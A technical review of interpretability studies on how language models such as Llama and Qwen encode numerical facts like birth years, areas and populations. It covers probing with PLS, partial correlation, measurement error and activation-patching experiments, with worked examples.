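| Start of work, birth year | 0.980 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Area, population | 0.574 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Elevation, population | −0.093 | −0.09 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Latitude, population | −0.286 | −0.29 | 0.31 | 1 |

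All three explanations predict almost the same score for start of work and birth year, so the highest cells in the matrix are the least useful for choosing between them. The predicted scores for area and population differ more, but noise lowers all of them, and a noisy shared code could easily score 0.57. Pairs with a weak or negative natural correlation are much more useful. For latitude and population, a shared code should give a clearly positive score, whereas correlated facts should give a negative one.

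Takagi and colleagues report that positive and negative correlations in the test set roughly carry over into the probe scores. This counts against a single code for all eight attributes, because such a code would make every score positive. Takagi and colleagues also report finding no single subspace that represents arbitrary numerical attributes. Some attributes might still share a code, and attributes stored along overlapping directions can produce negative scores if those directions meet at more than 90 degrees.

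Cells that combine people and places offer another test. Texas has no birth year, so a birth-year probe that ranks places by area must be using other information. In the Llama models, a few of these cells have moderate scores. A shared code could explain this, but so could a feature that has little to do with numbers, such as one that may reflect how well known an entity is. Populous places tend to be better known than villages, so if fame also varies with birth year in the training data, a birth-year probe could detect fame and rank places by population. The scores also differ between models, which makes a general explanation less likely.

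A more direct test for a shared code is to fit a probe on many attributes and test it on one that was left out. 峰岸, 高木 and colleagues (2025) did this in *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用*, an earlier Japanese paper by the same group on "scaling vectors" shared between numerical attributes. They used Llama 3.1 8B, nine attributes and the tenth-layer activation at the last token of each question. They transformed the labels for each attribute to follow roughly the same bell-shaped distribution, so that years and square kilometres could go into one regression. They then fitted PLS on eight attributes and measured how well its predictions ranked entities by the ninth.

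The probes could rank birth years, death years and areas without being trained on any labels for the attribute being ranked. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that several attributes share a direction for numerical size. A probe that had learned to detect a person's era could also explain the birth year result, because the training data still included death year and start of work.

The result for area is harder to explain this way. Their appendix names eight of the nine attributes, and the other place attributes it lists are elevation, latitude and longitude, none of which correlates strongly with area. Unless the unnamed attribute was population, correlated facts seem unlikely to explain the whole result, so it is the best evidence for a shared code in these probing experiments. But the code doesn't extend to every attribute. When 峰岸 and colleagues plotted activations for questions about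 latitude and longitude together, they found no common direction from low to high values like the one they found for birth and death years.

### What prompts without a question can settle

The prompt "Texas" produces the same activation whether a researcher is studying area, population or elevation. In the matrix for prompts that contain only a name, each source probe therefore gives one output per entity, and Takagi and colleagues compare that output with the true value of each target attribute. As with Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, a shared code can't explain overlap here, because the prompt doesn't request an attribute.

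Most of the overlap remains when there is no question. Without one, the average score between attributes falls from 0.251 to 0.206 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.207 to 0.190 in Qwen2.5-32B. Across the four models, the score without a question is 67% to 92% of the score with one. Most of the average score could therefore arise without a shared code.

Names alone can't show whether the remaining overlap comes from correlated facts or joint storage. For that, Takagi and colleagues use partial correlation.

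The rise in scores when a question is present does not prove that a shared code exists either. The question also makes probes more accurate on their own attribute, and a more accurate area probe will predict population better simply because area and population are correlated. A rough correction assumes that scores between attributes grow in the same proportion as scores within them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected score between attributes with the question present is then 0.206 × 0.818 / 0.736, or 0.229.

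| Model | Between, name only | Expected with a question | Observed with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.206 | 0.229 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.196 | 0.215 | 0.291 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.207 |

Greater accuracy accounts for most of the rise in both Qwen models, but only about a fifth of it in Llama 3.1 70B. Something else about processing a question brings the attributes closer together in that model, possibly a shared code. The change of token could also be responsible. The activation for "Texas" comes from the name itself, but with a question it comes from the question mark, where the model is preparing its answer. Information about the form of the answer, such as how many digits it will have, could be present at the question mark and absent at the name. A control question such as "What is Texas?" would keep the question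 mark without requesting a number.

### Differences between Llama and Qwen

Model size also affects the two families differently. With a question in the prompt, the average score between attributes rises from 0.251 in the smaller Llama model to 0.291 in the larger one, while the score within attributes falls slightly. In Qwen, the larger model scores 0.035 higher within attributes and only 0.011 higher between them.

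Takagi and colleagues also tested the probes using, for each pair of attributes, the five layer and rank settings that gave the highest absolute correlation with the target, rather than those that best predicted the source. This shows how much overlap a linear probe can find when the settings are chosen to maximize it. The overlap grows with model size in Llama, but the larger Qwen model improves only on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same attribute. They take this to suggest that Llama's representations are more entangled and those of the larger Qwen model more separate.

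These scores probably overestimate typical overlap, because choosing the highest of many correlations also favors those that are high by chance. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers to choose from and the 8B model has 32, so the extra layers could explain some of the growth in overlap in Llama. They can't easily explain the difference between the families, because Qwen2.5-32B also has many more layers than the 3B model (64 against 36), and overlap didn't grow in Qwen.

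When the prompt contains only an entity's name, however, the average score between attributes falls slightly with size in Llama, from 0.206 to 0.196, and rises slightly in Qwen, from 0.178 to 0.190. So the growth in Llama seems to depend on the question, and larger Llama models don't necessarily store facts about an entity in a more mixed form. Takagi and colleagues suggest that training data or architecture may explain why the families differ, but the experiment varies both at once. With only two sizes in each family, it also can't show whether overlap grows steadily with size in Llama or is just higher in the 70B model.

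## Separating two attributes with partial correlation

An area probe can predict population simply because larger places tend to have more people. Takagi and colleagues test for this with partial correlation, which uses regression to approximate comparing places of equal area.

### Correlating what is left over

Let A be the probe's output, B the true population and C the true area. The partial correlation of A and B, controlling for C, takes three steps:

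1. Fit a straight line that predicts A from C, and subtract its predictions from A.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Correlate the two sets of leftovers, called residuals.

The table below lists the five invented cities again, with the area probe's outputs on questions about population. Takagi and colleagues work with ranks, so the table shows ranks too, from −2 (lowest) to 2 (highest), with 0 in the middle.

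| City | Area | Population | Output | Output left over | Population left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averne | −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Brill | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Corvane | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Dunmere | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Estwick | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The best-fitting lines predict an output rank of 0.9 times the area rank and a population rank of 0.8 times the area rank. For Estwick, subtracting these predictions leaves 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for output and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 for population. The remainders in the last two columns have a correlation of 0.69, down from 0.90 before the subtraction, so area explains only part of the agreement between output and population. Most of the rest comes from Estwick, where both population and output are higher than expected for its area.

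The general formula follows from the same steps. Scale A, B and C to have mean 0 and variance 1. The slope of the best line is then equal to the correlation, so the residuals are $A - r(A,C)\,C$ and $B - r(B,C)\,C$. The average of their product is $r(A,B) - r(A,C)\,r(B,C)$, and their variances are $1 - r(A,C)^2$ and $1 - r(B,C)^2$. Dividing the first quantity by the square root of the product of the other two gives

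$$r(A,B\mid C) = \frac{r(A,B) - r(A,C)\,r(B,C)}{\sqrt{\left(1-r(A,C)^2\right)\left(1-r(B,C)^2\right)}}.$$

For the five cities, this is (0.90 − 0.90 × 0.80) / √(0.19 × 0.36), or 0.69 again. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/partsp*, a help page from a research unit in Cambridge, confirms that either method gives the Spearman version, as long as the regressions use ranks.

All three correlations must come from the same entities. The test-set correlations meet this condition, but the natural correlations from the larger Wikidata samples don't, because those samples cover different sets of people.

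### Two partial correlations for each probe

For each pair of attributes, Takagi and colleagues calculate two partial correlations. With area as the source and population as the target, they are:

- **Fidelity.** Run the area probe on questions such as "What is the area of San Diego?" and correlate its outputs with the true areas, controlling for the true populations.
- **Contamination.** Run the same probe on questions such as "What is the population of San Diego?" and correlate its outputs with the true populations, controlling for the true areas.

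If $Y_s$ and $Y_t$ are the true values of the source and target, and $\hat Y_s$ and $\hat Y_t$ are the source probe's outputs on questions about each, then

$$\text{fidelity} = r(\hat Y_s, Y_s \mid Y_t), \qquad \text{contamination} = r(\hat Y_t, Y_t \mid Y_s).$$

The 0.69 above is a contamination score, since the outputs came from questions about population.

The two scores can both be high and don't add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the probe's output. Contamination also depends heavily on noise. Suppose area and population are scaled as before, with a correlation of 0.574, and the probe's output is area plus 0.2 times population plus random noise. Contamination is 0.31 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.85 if the standard deviation is 0.1, although the probe mixes in the same amount of population in both cases. Regressing the output on both attributes at once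 measures mixing more directly, and would give weights of about 1 and 0.2 at either noise level.

### Results across layers

Takagi and colleagues report both scores layer by layer for two strongly correlated pairs. At each layer, they average over the three PLS ranks that best predict the source attribute. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source probe | Target | Fidelity | Contamination |
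|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | Peaks above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

Within each pair, one probe mostly follows its own attribute, while the other also follows the other attribute to a considerable extent. The ordinary correlations don't show this difference for area and population, because the area probe predicts population about as well as the population probe predicts area. For the two years, the ordinary correlation rises quickly up to layer 10 and then levels off.

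The other three models show broadly the same asymmetry. Qwen2.5-32B has less contamination than Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the birth-year probe again has higher fidelity and lower contamination than the start-of-work probe. In these two models, the gap between the two scores is also smaller for the area probe than for the population probe.

Chance variation between samples of entities is too small to explain the gaps in Llama 3.1 8B. An approximation in *Spearman's Rho Test*, a page of software documentation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.29 for a partial correlation of 0.20 across 402 people, and about 0.34 to 0.46 for one of 0.40 across 777 places. Systematic errors are a bigger concern, especially for the two years.

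### Attributes that nearly coincide

When two attributes are almost perfectly correlated, controlling for one leaves very little variation in the other. Small differences between ordinary correlations then become large differences between partial correlations. In the first three rows below, the natural correlation is 0.98, as for birth year and start of work. In the last two, it is 0.574, as for population and area. All the partial correlations in a row are for the same set of outputs.

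| Natural correlation | Output with first attribute | Output with second attribute | Partial, first | Partial, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.574 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 0.574 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

For the two years, moving each ordinary correlation by 0.02 completely reverses the result. The same move hardly matters for population and area. (The second correlation has to be lower there: an output that correlates at 0.90 with population can't correlate above 0.874 with area.)

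The difference also shows in R², because the square of a partial correlation is the share of the remaining variance that the probe's output explains. Area alone explains 33% of the variance in population ranks, and adding the output of an area probe with a contamination of 0.4 raises this to 44%. Start of work alone explains 96.0% of the variance in birth-year ranks, and the same contamination raises this only to 96.7%.

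Fidelity also means something different for each pair. Suppose that a probe reads only its source attribute, with some noise, so that all its correlation with the target comes from the natural correlation. Its fidelity depends on its accuracy as follows:

| Correlation with source attribute | Fidelity, natural correlation 0.98 | Fidelity, natural correlation 0.574 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
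| 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

A fidelity of just over 0.3 for birth year is therefore about what we would expect from a fairly accurate probe even with no mixing. So the fidelities of 0.3 for birth year and 0.7 for population don't show that Llama 3.1 8B keeps birth year less distinct from other attributes than it keeps population.

### Different questions, different activations

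Fidelity uses activations from questions about the source, and contamination uses activations from questions about the target. So higher contamination than fidelity for the start-of-work probe doesn't show that its output follows birth year more closely than start of work on any one question.

Two further partial correlations would help. One measures whether the area probe picks up population when the question is about area, and the other whether it still picks up area when the question is about population. The next table shows all four scores for the area probe under the three explanations for overlap. The scores are calculated with a natural correlation of 0.574, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and, for joint storage, a population weight of 0.6.

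| Explanation | Area question: area (fidelity) | Area question: population | Population question: area | Population question: population (contamination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated facts | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Joint storage | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Shared code | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

Fidelity is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish the explanations. Contamination distinguishes correlated facts from the other two explanations, but only the middle columns distinguish joint storage from a shared code. Takagi and colleagues calculate the outer two columns. Prompts that contain only a name would also help, because they rule out a shared code.

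### Errors in the control

Partial correlation removes only the influence of the control's recorded values, so some of the confounding remains if those values are inaccurate. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, because just 40% of the variance in the ratings comes from the temperature (a reliability of 0.40) and the rest is error.

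For a probe, the relevant error is any difference between the Wikidata value and the value the model represents. For example, Wikidata might give the area inside a city's administrative boundary, while the training text mostly describes its built-up area. The probe's output would then follow the built-up area, and controlling for the administrative area wouldn't fully remove its correlation with population.

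The table below shows how much contamination this can create. In this example, the probe has no mixing, its output correlates at 0.90 with the model's value for the source attribute, and Wikidata records the target attribute without error.

| Reliability of recorded source values | Contamination, natural correlation 0.98 | Contamination, natural correlation 0.574 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
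| 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | Not possible | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | Not possible | 0.45 |

(Two recorded attributes can't correlate at 0.98 if either is very unreliable.)

For the years, a reliability of 0.97 is enough to produce a contamination of 0.29. If the recorded years had a standard deviation of 100 years, this would mean errors of about 17 years. An error of that size is large for a modern athlete but not for a medieval painter, whose first commission may be lost and whose "start of work" could mean the beginning of an apprenticeship. Birth years are usually less open to interpretation. Differences in how well Wikidata records the two attributes could therefore explain some of the asymmetry between them.

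The area probe's contamination of more than 0.4 is harder to explain this way, because it would require a reliability of about 0.60, which seems too low even if definitions of area vary. Some of the contamination probably comes from the activations or from the way PLS fits the probe.

Westfall and Yarkoni show that false positives become more common as the sample grows, because the leftover confounding becomes easier to detect. They also warn against concluding that two measures capture distinct things because each predicts an outcome when the other is controlled for, since both could be noisy measures of the same thing. In one of their examples, with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8, this mistake happens more than 65% of the time.

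Birth year and start of work could likewise be imperfect measures of the period in which a person lived. Suppose that each has a reliability of 0.98 as a measure of that period, and that a probe's output correlates at 0.90 with the period. The output's partial correlation with each year, controlling for the other, is then 0.20. Someone could conclude that the probe reads a mixture of two separate numbers, although it reads only the period.

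Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate relations between the underlying quantities and model measurement error separately. These models normally need several measurements of each quantity. With only one value per attribute, as in Wikidata, the analyst has to assume a reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. Contamination that disappeared at an assumed reliability of 0.97 would be weak evidence of mixing.

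### Curved relations and other confounders

Partial correlation on ranks can handle a curved relation between area and population, as long as one consistently rises or consistently falls as the other increases. But the regression still fits a straight line through the ranks, so it can miss a relation that changes direction. Suppose two quantities depend only on distance from the equator, and towns are spread evenly from 40° south to 40° north. Neither quantity correlates with latitude, because each takes the same values on both sides of the equator. Controlling for latitude therefore leaves the correlation between the two quantities unchanged, although latitude completely determines both.

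Even without such a reversal, a partial rank correlation can be nonzero when the control explains the whole relation. Korn (1984) showed this in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence* for the usual versions based on Pearson, Kendall and Spearman correlations. But the discrepancy can be small. If two normally distributed quantities each have a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with a third, and are independent given the third, their partial Spearman correlation is only about 0.01. This is a minor problem for birth year and start of work, which rise together, but it may be a larger one for latitude and longitude.

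*Confidence Intervals for Partial Rank Correlations* (2012) studies a coefficient with a clearer meaning. It compares only entities that are adjacent when sorted by the control. In the five-city example, sorting by area gives Averne, Corvane, Brill, Estwick and Dunmere. For each adjacent pair in this list, we check whether the city with more people also has the higher output. It does in three of the four pairs, all except Corvane and Brill. With hundreds of places, adjacent entries would have nearly equal areas, whatever the shape of the relation between area and population.

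A harder problem is that each score controls for only one attribute. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest factor analysis or causal methods when there are several confounders. Fame is an obvious possible confounder. Suppose fame correlates at 0.6 with population and 0.3 with area, and the area probe's output is area plus half of fame plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe doesn't use population, but its contamination is still 0.38. Controlling for both area and fame would reduce this to zero.

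The calculation itself extends easily to several controls: regress both quantities on all of them at once, then correlate the residuals. Equivalently, one can invert the matrix of correlations between all the variables. If $d_{ij}$ are the entries of the inverse, the partial correlation of variables $i$ and $j$ given all the others is

$$-\frac{d_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_{ii}\,d_{jj}}}.$$

The number of links to an entity in Wikidata is only a rough measure of its fame, so controlling for it would leave some confounding. Controls that correlate strongly with the attribute of interest also make the result less stable. Controlling for start of work leaves little variation in birth year, and controlling for death year as well would leave even less.

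### Balanced sets of entities

Researchers can also choose entities whose attributes are uncorrelated, rather than adjusting for a correlation afterwards. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists matching, a related approach, alongside regression as a way to control for a variable. For area and population, a researcher could divide places into bands by area and draw the same mix of populations from each band. If the area probe read only area, its output would have zero correlation with population in this test set, and the researcher wouldn't need regression to show it.

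Balancing the training set stops PLS from mixing population into an area probe merely because the two attributes are correlated. If contamination fell sharply after researchers balanced only the training set, much of it would have come from how they fitted the probe.

A drawback of balanced sets is that they contain many unusual places, such as crowded small towns and huge, nearly empty municipalities, which the model may know less about. Balancing area against population also does not control for fame or country.

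For birth year and start of work, a balanced set covering several centuries is impossible, because nobody born in 1850 started work in 1700. Researchers could instead use people born in the same decade. If the age at which people start work has a standard deviation of 10 years, the correlation between the two years within that decade falls to about 0.28. The probe would then have to distinguish people born only a few years apart. Barenholtz's weak results for death year within centuries suggest that this would be difficult.

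### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) fits new probes with the control as an extra input, to measure what an activation contributes beyond a baseline such as the fixed vector for a word. Researchers had usually fitted one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtracted the baseline's score from the activation's. This can be misleading if the two contain different information. For example, an activation that indicates a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous would score worse than the baseline, because most words aren't ambiguous, but it would still add useful information.

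In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline $c$, and only one also receives the activation $x$. The other gets a vector of zeros in its place:

$$\text{score} = \text{Perf}([c; x]) - \text{Perf}([c; 0]).$$

Here Perf is performance on held-out data. The score measures only how much the activation improves on the baseline, and it isn't lowered when the activation lacks information that the baseline has. With a suitable measure of performance, the score estimates how much usable information the activation adds, meaning information that the chosen kind of probe can extract.

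Hewitt and colleagues tested this on five properties of language, using ELMo and another early language model, RoBERTa. With ordinary subtraction, ELMo's two upper layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits for part of speech, which suggested that the second had lost information. With conditional probing, they scored 0.22 and 0.20. The part-of-speech information that RoBERTa's later layers appeared to lose was already available in the input vectors. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the pattern.

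To adapt the method to numbers, one could use the true area as the baseline and test whether adding the activation improves the prediction of population. This would show whether the activation contains information about population that area doesn't provide, but not whether the area probe picks up that information. To test that, the extra input should be the area probe's output instead of the whole activation. With linear regression on ranks, this comparison gives essentially the same information as contamination. A more flexible probe could also remove curved relations with area, which ordinary partial correlation can't. Errors in the recorded areas would remain a problem with either kind of probe.

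### Interpreting the asymmetry

Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models encode birth year more strongly than start of work, and that population dominates area in a subspace that both attributes share. This asymmetry appears in both model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model, but several arrangements could produce it.

The two probes could differ because one attribute moves the activation farther than the other. The angle between their directions can't explain the difference alone, because it is the same for both. Suppose that one unit of population moves the activation twice as far as one unit of area, along directions about 73 degrees apart. The value along the area direction is then $a + 0.6p$, and the value along the population direction is $2p + 0.3a$. With noise of standard deviation 1, the area probe has a fidelity of 0.63 and a contamination of 0.44, while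 the population probe has 0.85 and 0.24. These are close to the results for Llama 3.1 8B, so "population dominates area" could simply mean that population moves the activation farther.

For birth year and start of work, two different arrangements give a similar pattern. In the first, the model keeps the attributes on separate directions, but Wikidata's data on start of work has a reliability of 0.97. In the second, the model uses a single direction for whichever year is being asked about, and it hasn't learned when people started work, so it adds a fixed number of years to their birth year. Both calculations assume a natural correlation of 0.98 and probes that correlate at 0.90 with the value the model uses.

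| | Birth-year probe: fidelity | Birth-year probe: contamination | Start-of-work probe: fidelity | Start-of-work probe: contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Above 0.3 | Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Separate directions, recording errors | 0.38 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| One direction, start of work guessed | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the two probes read the same direction. One looks faithful and the other contaminated only because the model represents people's birth years accurately and estimates their other attributes. The asymmetry is therefore compatible with the attributes having completely separate directions or sharing a single one.

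Replacing the recorded values with the model's own answers, as Heinzerling and Inui did when fitting their probes, would help to tell these arrangements apart. If recording errors in Wikidata cause the contamination, controlling for the model's answer about when each person started work should remove most of it. If the model guesses that year from the birth year, its answers should correlate with birth year even more closely than the recorded years do, and they should have little relation to the true start of work after controlling for true birth year.

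## Changing one attribute and watching the others

Researchers use patching to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, which partial correlations can't show. They change an activation while the model runs and see how its answer changes. Patching also provides evidence about overlap. If an edit along the population direction also changes the answer about area, the edit has changed something that both answers depend on.

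### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui patched Llama 2, which dates from 2023. This is their procedure for Popper's birth year:

1. Fit PLS to the activations for 1,000 other people. Each component gives one direction $u$.
2. Choose a direction and 80 edit sizes $\alpha$, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The range matches how far the activations of real entities spread along that direction.
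3. Ask "In what year was Karl Popper born? One word answer only."
4. While the model processes the question, replace the activation $x$ near the end of the name with $x + \alpha u$. They did this at up to four tokens and in five neighbouring layers, because later layers can partly undo a change.
5. Record the answer and repeat with the next edit size.
6. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the edit sizes and the answers.

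The table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers for three of the top six components, with edit sizes rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Edit size | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
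| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

All three directions affect the model's answer. The first covaries most with birth year, but another changes the answer more smoothly. The second can make Popper younger in the model's answer, but not older.

Heinzerling and Inui edited the population of Zittau, a town for which the unedited model gives 40,000. The answers after editing ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, but the correlation was still 0.98. The answers also jumped between a few values, possibly because some numbers, such as the population of the Earth, are very common in the training text.

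### Effects and side effects in Llama 2

Heinzerling and Inui then edited along the direction for one attribute while asking about another. They did this for every combination of their six attributes and three more, and averaged the Spearman correlations over 100 entities per attribute.

| Model | Mean effect on the edited attribute | Mean side effect on other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
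| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the 7B model, an edit affects other attributes almost as consistently as the intended one. The difference is much larger in the 13B model, where edits affect the intended attribute more consistently but the side effects are no smaller. Birth-year edits there move birth years with a correlation of 0.84 and death years with a correlation of 0.68.

Natural correlations can't explain averages this high, since most pairs of these attributes are nearly uncorrelated in the world. Many of the combinations also mix attributes of people and places, and a town, for example, has no birth year. Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that the attributes in the 7B model share a generic small-to-large subspace, and that the 13B model combines generic directions with more specific ones for each attribute. They say the idea needs more work.

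The matrix has some weaknesses as evidence for this. It contains no random directions, so it doesn't show how much of the side effect would result from any large disturbance. It also measures only whether answers rise with the edit, not by how much. Suppose an answer changes only once, to a higher value, and the new value holds for a share $q$ of the edit sizes. The Spearman correlation is then about

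$$\sqrt{3q(1-q)}.$$

An answer that changes once, halfway through the edits, scores 0.87, and one that changes only for the largest tenth of the edits scores 0.52. A mean side effect of 0.53 could therefore come from answers that stay the same for most edits.

峰岸 and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a similar pattern. They patched the tenth layer with 21 edit sizes, and side effects were larger between attributes whose probes also predicted each other. Birth-year and death-year edits each moved the other attribute. In one example, birth-year edits changed the model's answer for Diana Mosley's birth year from 1910 to years ranging from 1848 to 1960. Birth-year edits also easily affected other attributes, and the group suggests that the birth-year direction lies close to the numerical-size direction they had found with probes.

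Some side effects may come from PLS instead of the model. In the earlier example of an activation with one entry for population and one for area, which correlate at 0.574, an edit along the first PLS weight direction raises area by 0.57 units for each unit of population. 峰岸 and colleagues edited along PLS loadings instead, which describe how the activations vary with the component's score. In the example, this direction is proportional to

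$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + 0.574^2 \\ 0.574 + 0.574 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.33 \\ 1.15 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the edit raises area by 0.86 units for each unit of population. The model in this example keeps the attributes completely separate, and the side effect arises only because the edit changes both. This can't explain side effects between unrelated attributes, but it could explain some of those between birth year and death year.

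### Edit size and layer

The comparison between the 7B and 13B models also depends on where and how strongly one edits them. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested this for concepts such as Paris in 17 models. They added a "Paris" direction to the activations and measured how much this raised the probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo.

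With a fixed edit size in raw units, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. But the same raw edit could amount to anything from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore defined the edit as a fraction $c$ of the length of the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|},$$

where $d$ is the concept direction. They also chose the layer and edit size on one set of concepts and tested them on others. Steering still worked in every Qwen3 model from 0.6B to 14B, but its effect no longer had a statistically significant trend with size. The 95% confidence interval still allowed a moderate increase.

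The choice of layer mattered a lot. With one hand-picked layer and edit size, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 across the five model sizes. With the layer and edit size chosen using other concepts, it was 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The effect rose with edit size up to a point, then fell as stronger edits disrupted the output.

Heinzerling and Inui avoided part of the problem by scaling their edits to the spread of real activations. However, they chose which layer and tokens to edit through a coarse search on one attribute, then used that choice in every experiment. If it suits the 13B model better than the other model, it could widen the gap between intended effects and side effects in the 13B model, even if both models represent numbers in the same way.

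Wu and colleagues count a concept as steerable only if its direction favours it over a control concept, the control's direction favours the control, and random directions favour neither. An equivalent test for numbers would require a population edit to change the model's population answer more than its area answer, an area edit to do the reverse, and random edits of the same length to change neither answer more than the other. Comparing these changes would require a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations each answer moves.

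### Warranted and unwarranted side effects

Changing one attribute should have some side effects in a consistent model, as Heinzerling and Inui point out for birth and death years. Averaging all the side effects counts these expected ones as interference.

To separate the two, we first work out how far the second answer should move. Popper died in 1994, aged 92. The table gives two standards for his death year, assuming a longest plausible life of 120 years, and includes Zittau's population for comparison.

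| Edited birth year | Death year, changed only if necessary | Death year, if he still lives 92 years | Population of Zittau after the same edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1994 | 2021 | 40,000 |
| 1882 | 1994 | 1974 | 40,000 |
| 1815 | 1935 or earlier | 1907 | 40,000 |

Neither standard is obviously correct for 1929, so a change in the death year may or may not be warranted. For 1815, the death year has to change. A birth-year edit never warrants a change in Zittau's population.

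Comparing edits of different sizes would also help distinguish these explanations. If the model only applies a limit on life spans, Popper's death year should stay the same until the edited birth year makes it impossible. If the model keeps the length of his life constant, his death year should move by one year for each year the birth year moves. A generic small-to-large direction would also move the death year, but it would move Zittau's population too.

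A more direct standard is the model's answer when the prompt includes the same change in words. One could write "Suppose Karl Popper was born in 1929" and ask when he died. If this prompt moves the model's answer by 20 years and an edit that produces the same birth year moves it by 50, about 30 years of the edit's side effect are unwarranted. A number in the prompt can bias the answer, so a control prompt should mention 1929 in an unrelated sentence.

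By these standards, little of the side effect in Llama 2 13B looks warranted. The correlation of 0.68 between birth-year edits and death years is only 0.10 above the average for all pairs of attributes, most of which aren't linked as closely as birth and death years are. The correlations don't measure the size of the changes, though, so death years could still move much further than the other attributes.

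### Edits that change comparisons

The edits so far have changed numbers that the model outputs directly. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same kind of direction affects comparisons, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They used birth years, death years and latitudes, mainly with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

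The researchers first removed entities whose numbers the model didn't know, then wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions about pairs of the rest. With the best of ten prompts, the model correctly answered about 75% of the questions about years, but only 56% of those about latitude. PLS with five components recovered all three attributes from activations at the names, with an R² above 0.8. To edit the activations, the researchers added a multiple of the first PLS direction at the last token of the second name and left the first name unchanged. They then counted how many answers changed and compared that with the number that changed after edits along random directions.

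For birth and death years, the PLS direction changed far more answers than random directions did. For latitude, the gap was narrower, and El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest the direction may not matter much for this attribute. Since the model was barely better than chance on latitude questions, it may not have been comparing latitudes, even though a probe could recover them.

Edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, the effect for birth year peaked around layer 11 and was gone by layer 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect peaked twice, around layers 3 and 12, and was also gone after about layer 16. This fits El-Shangiti and colleagues' interpretation that the model retrieves the numbers early and compares them later.

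El-Shangiti and colleagues count every changed answer, whichever way it changed. A stricter test would check that making the second person younger changes the answer to "Was the first born before the second?" from "no" to "yes", and that making the second person older does the opposite. They acknowledge that they didn't fully explore how the result depends on the size of the edit.

Even if a direction can change a comparison, the model may not rely on it much in ordinary use. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied unedited answers from ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model for individual numbers, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and also which river was longer. They did this for ten attributes, including city population and mountain elevation, with 12 prompts for each pair of entities.

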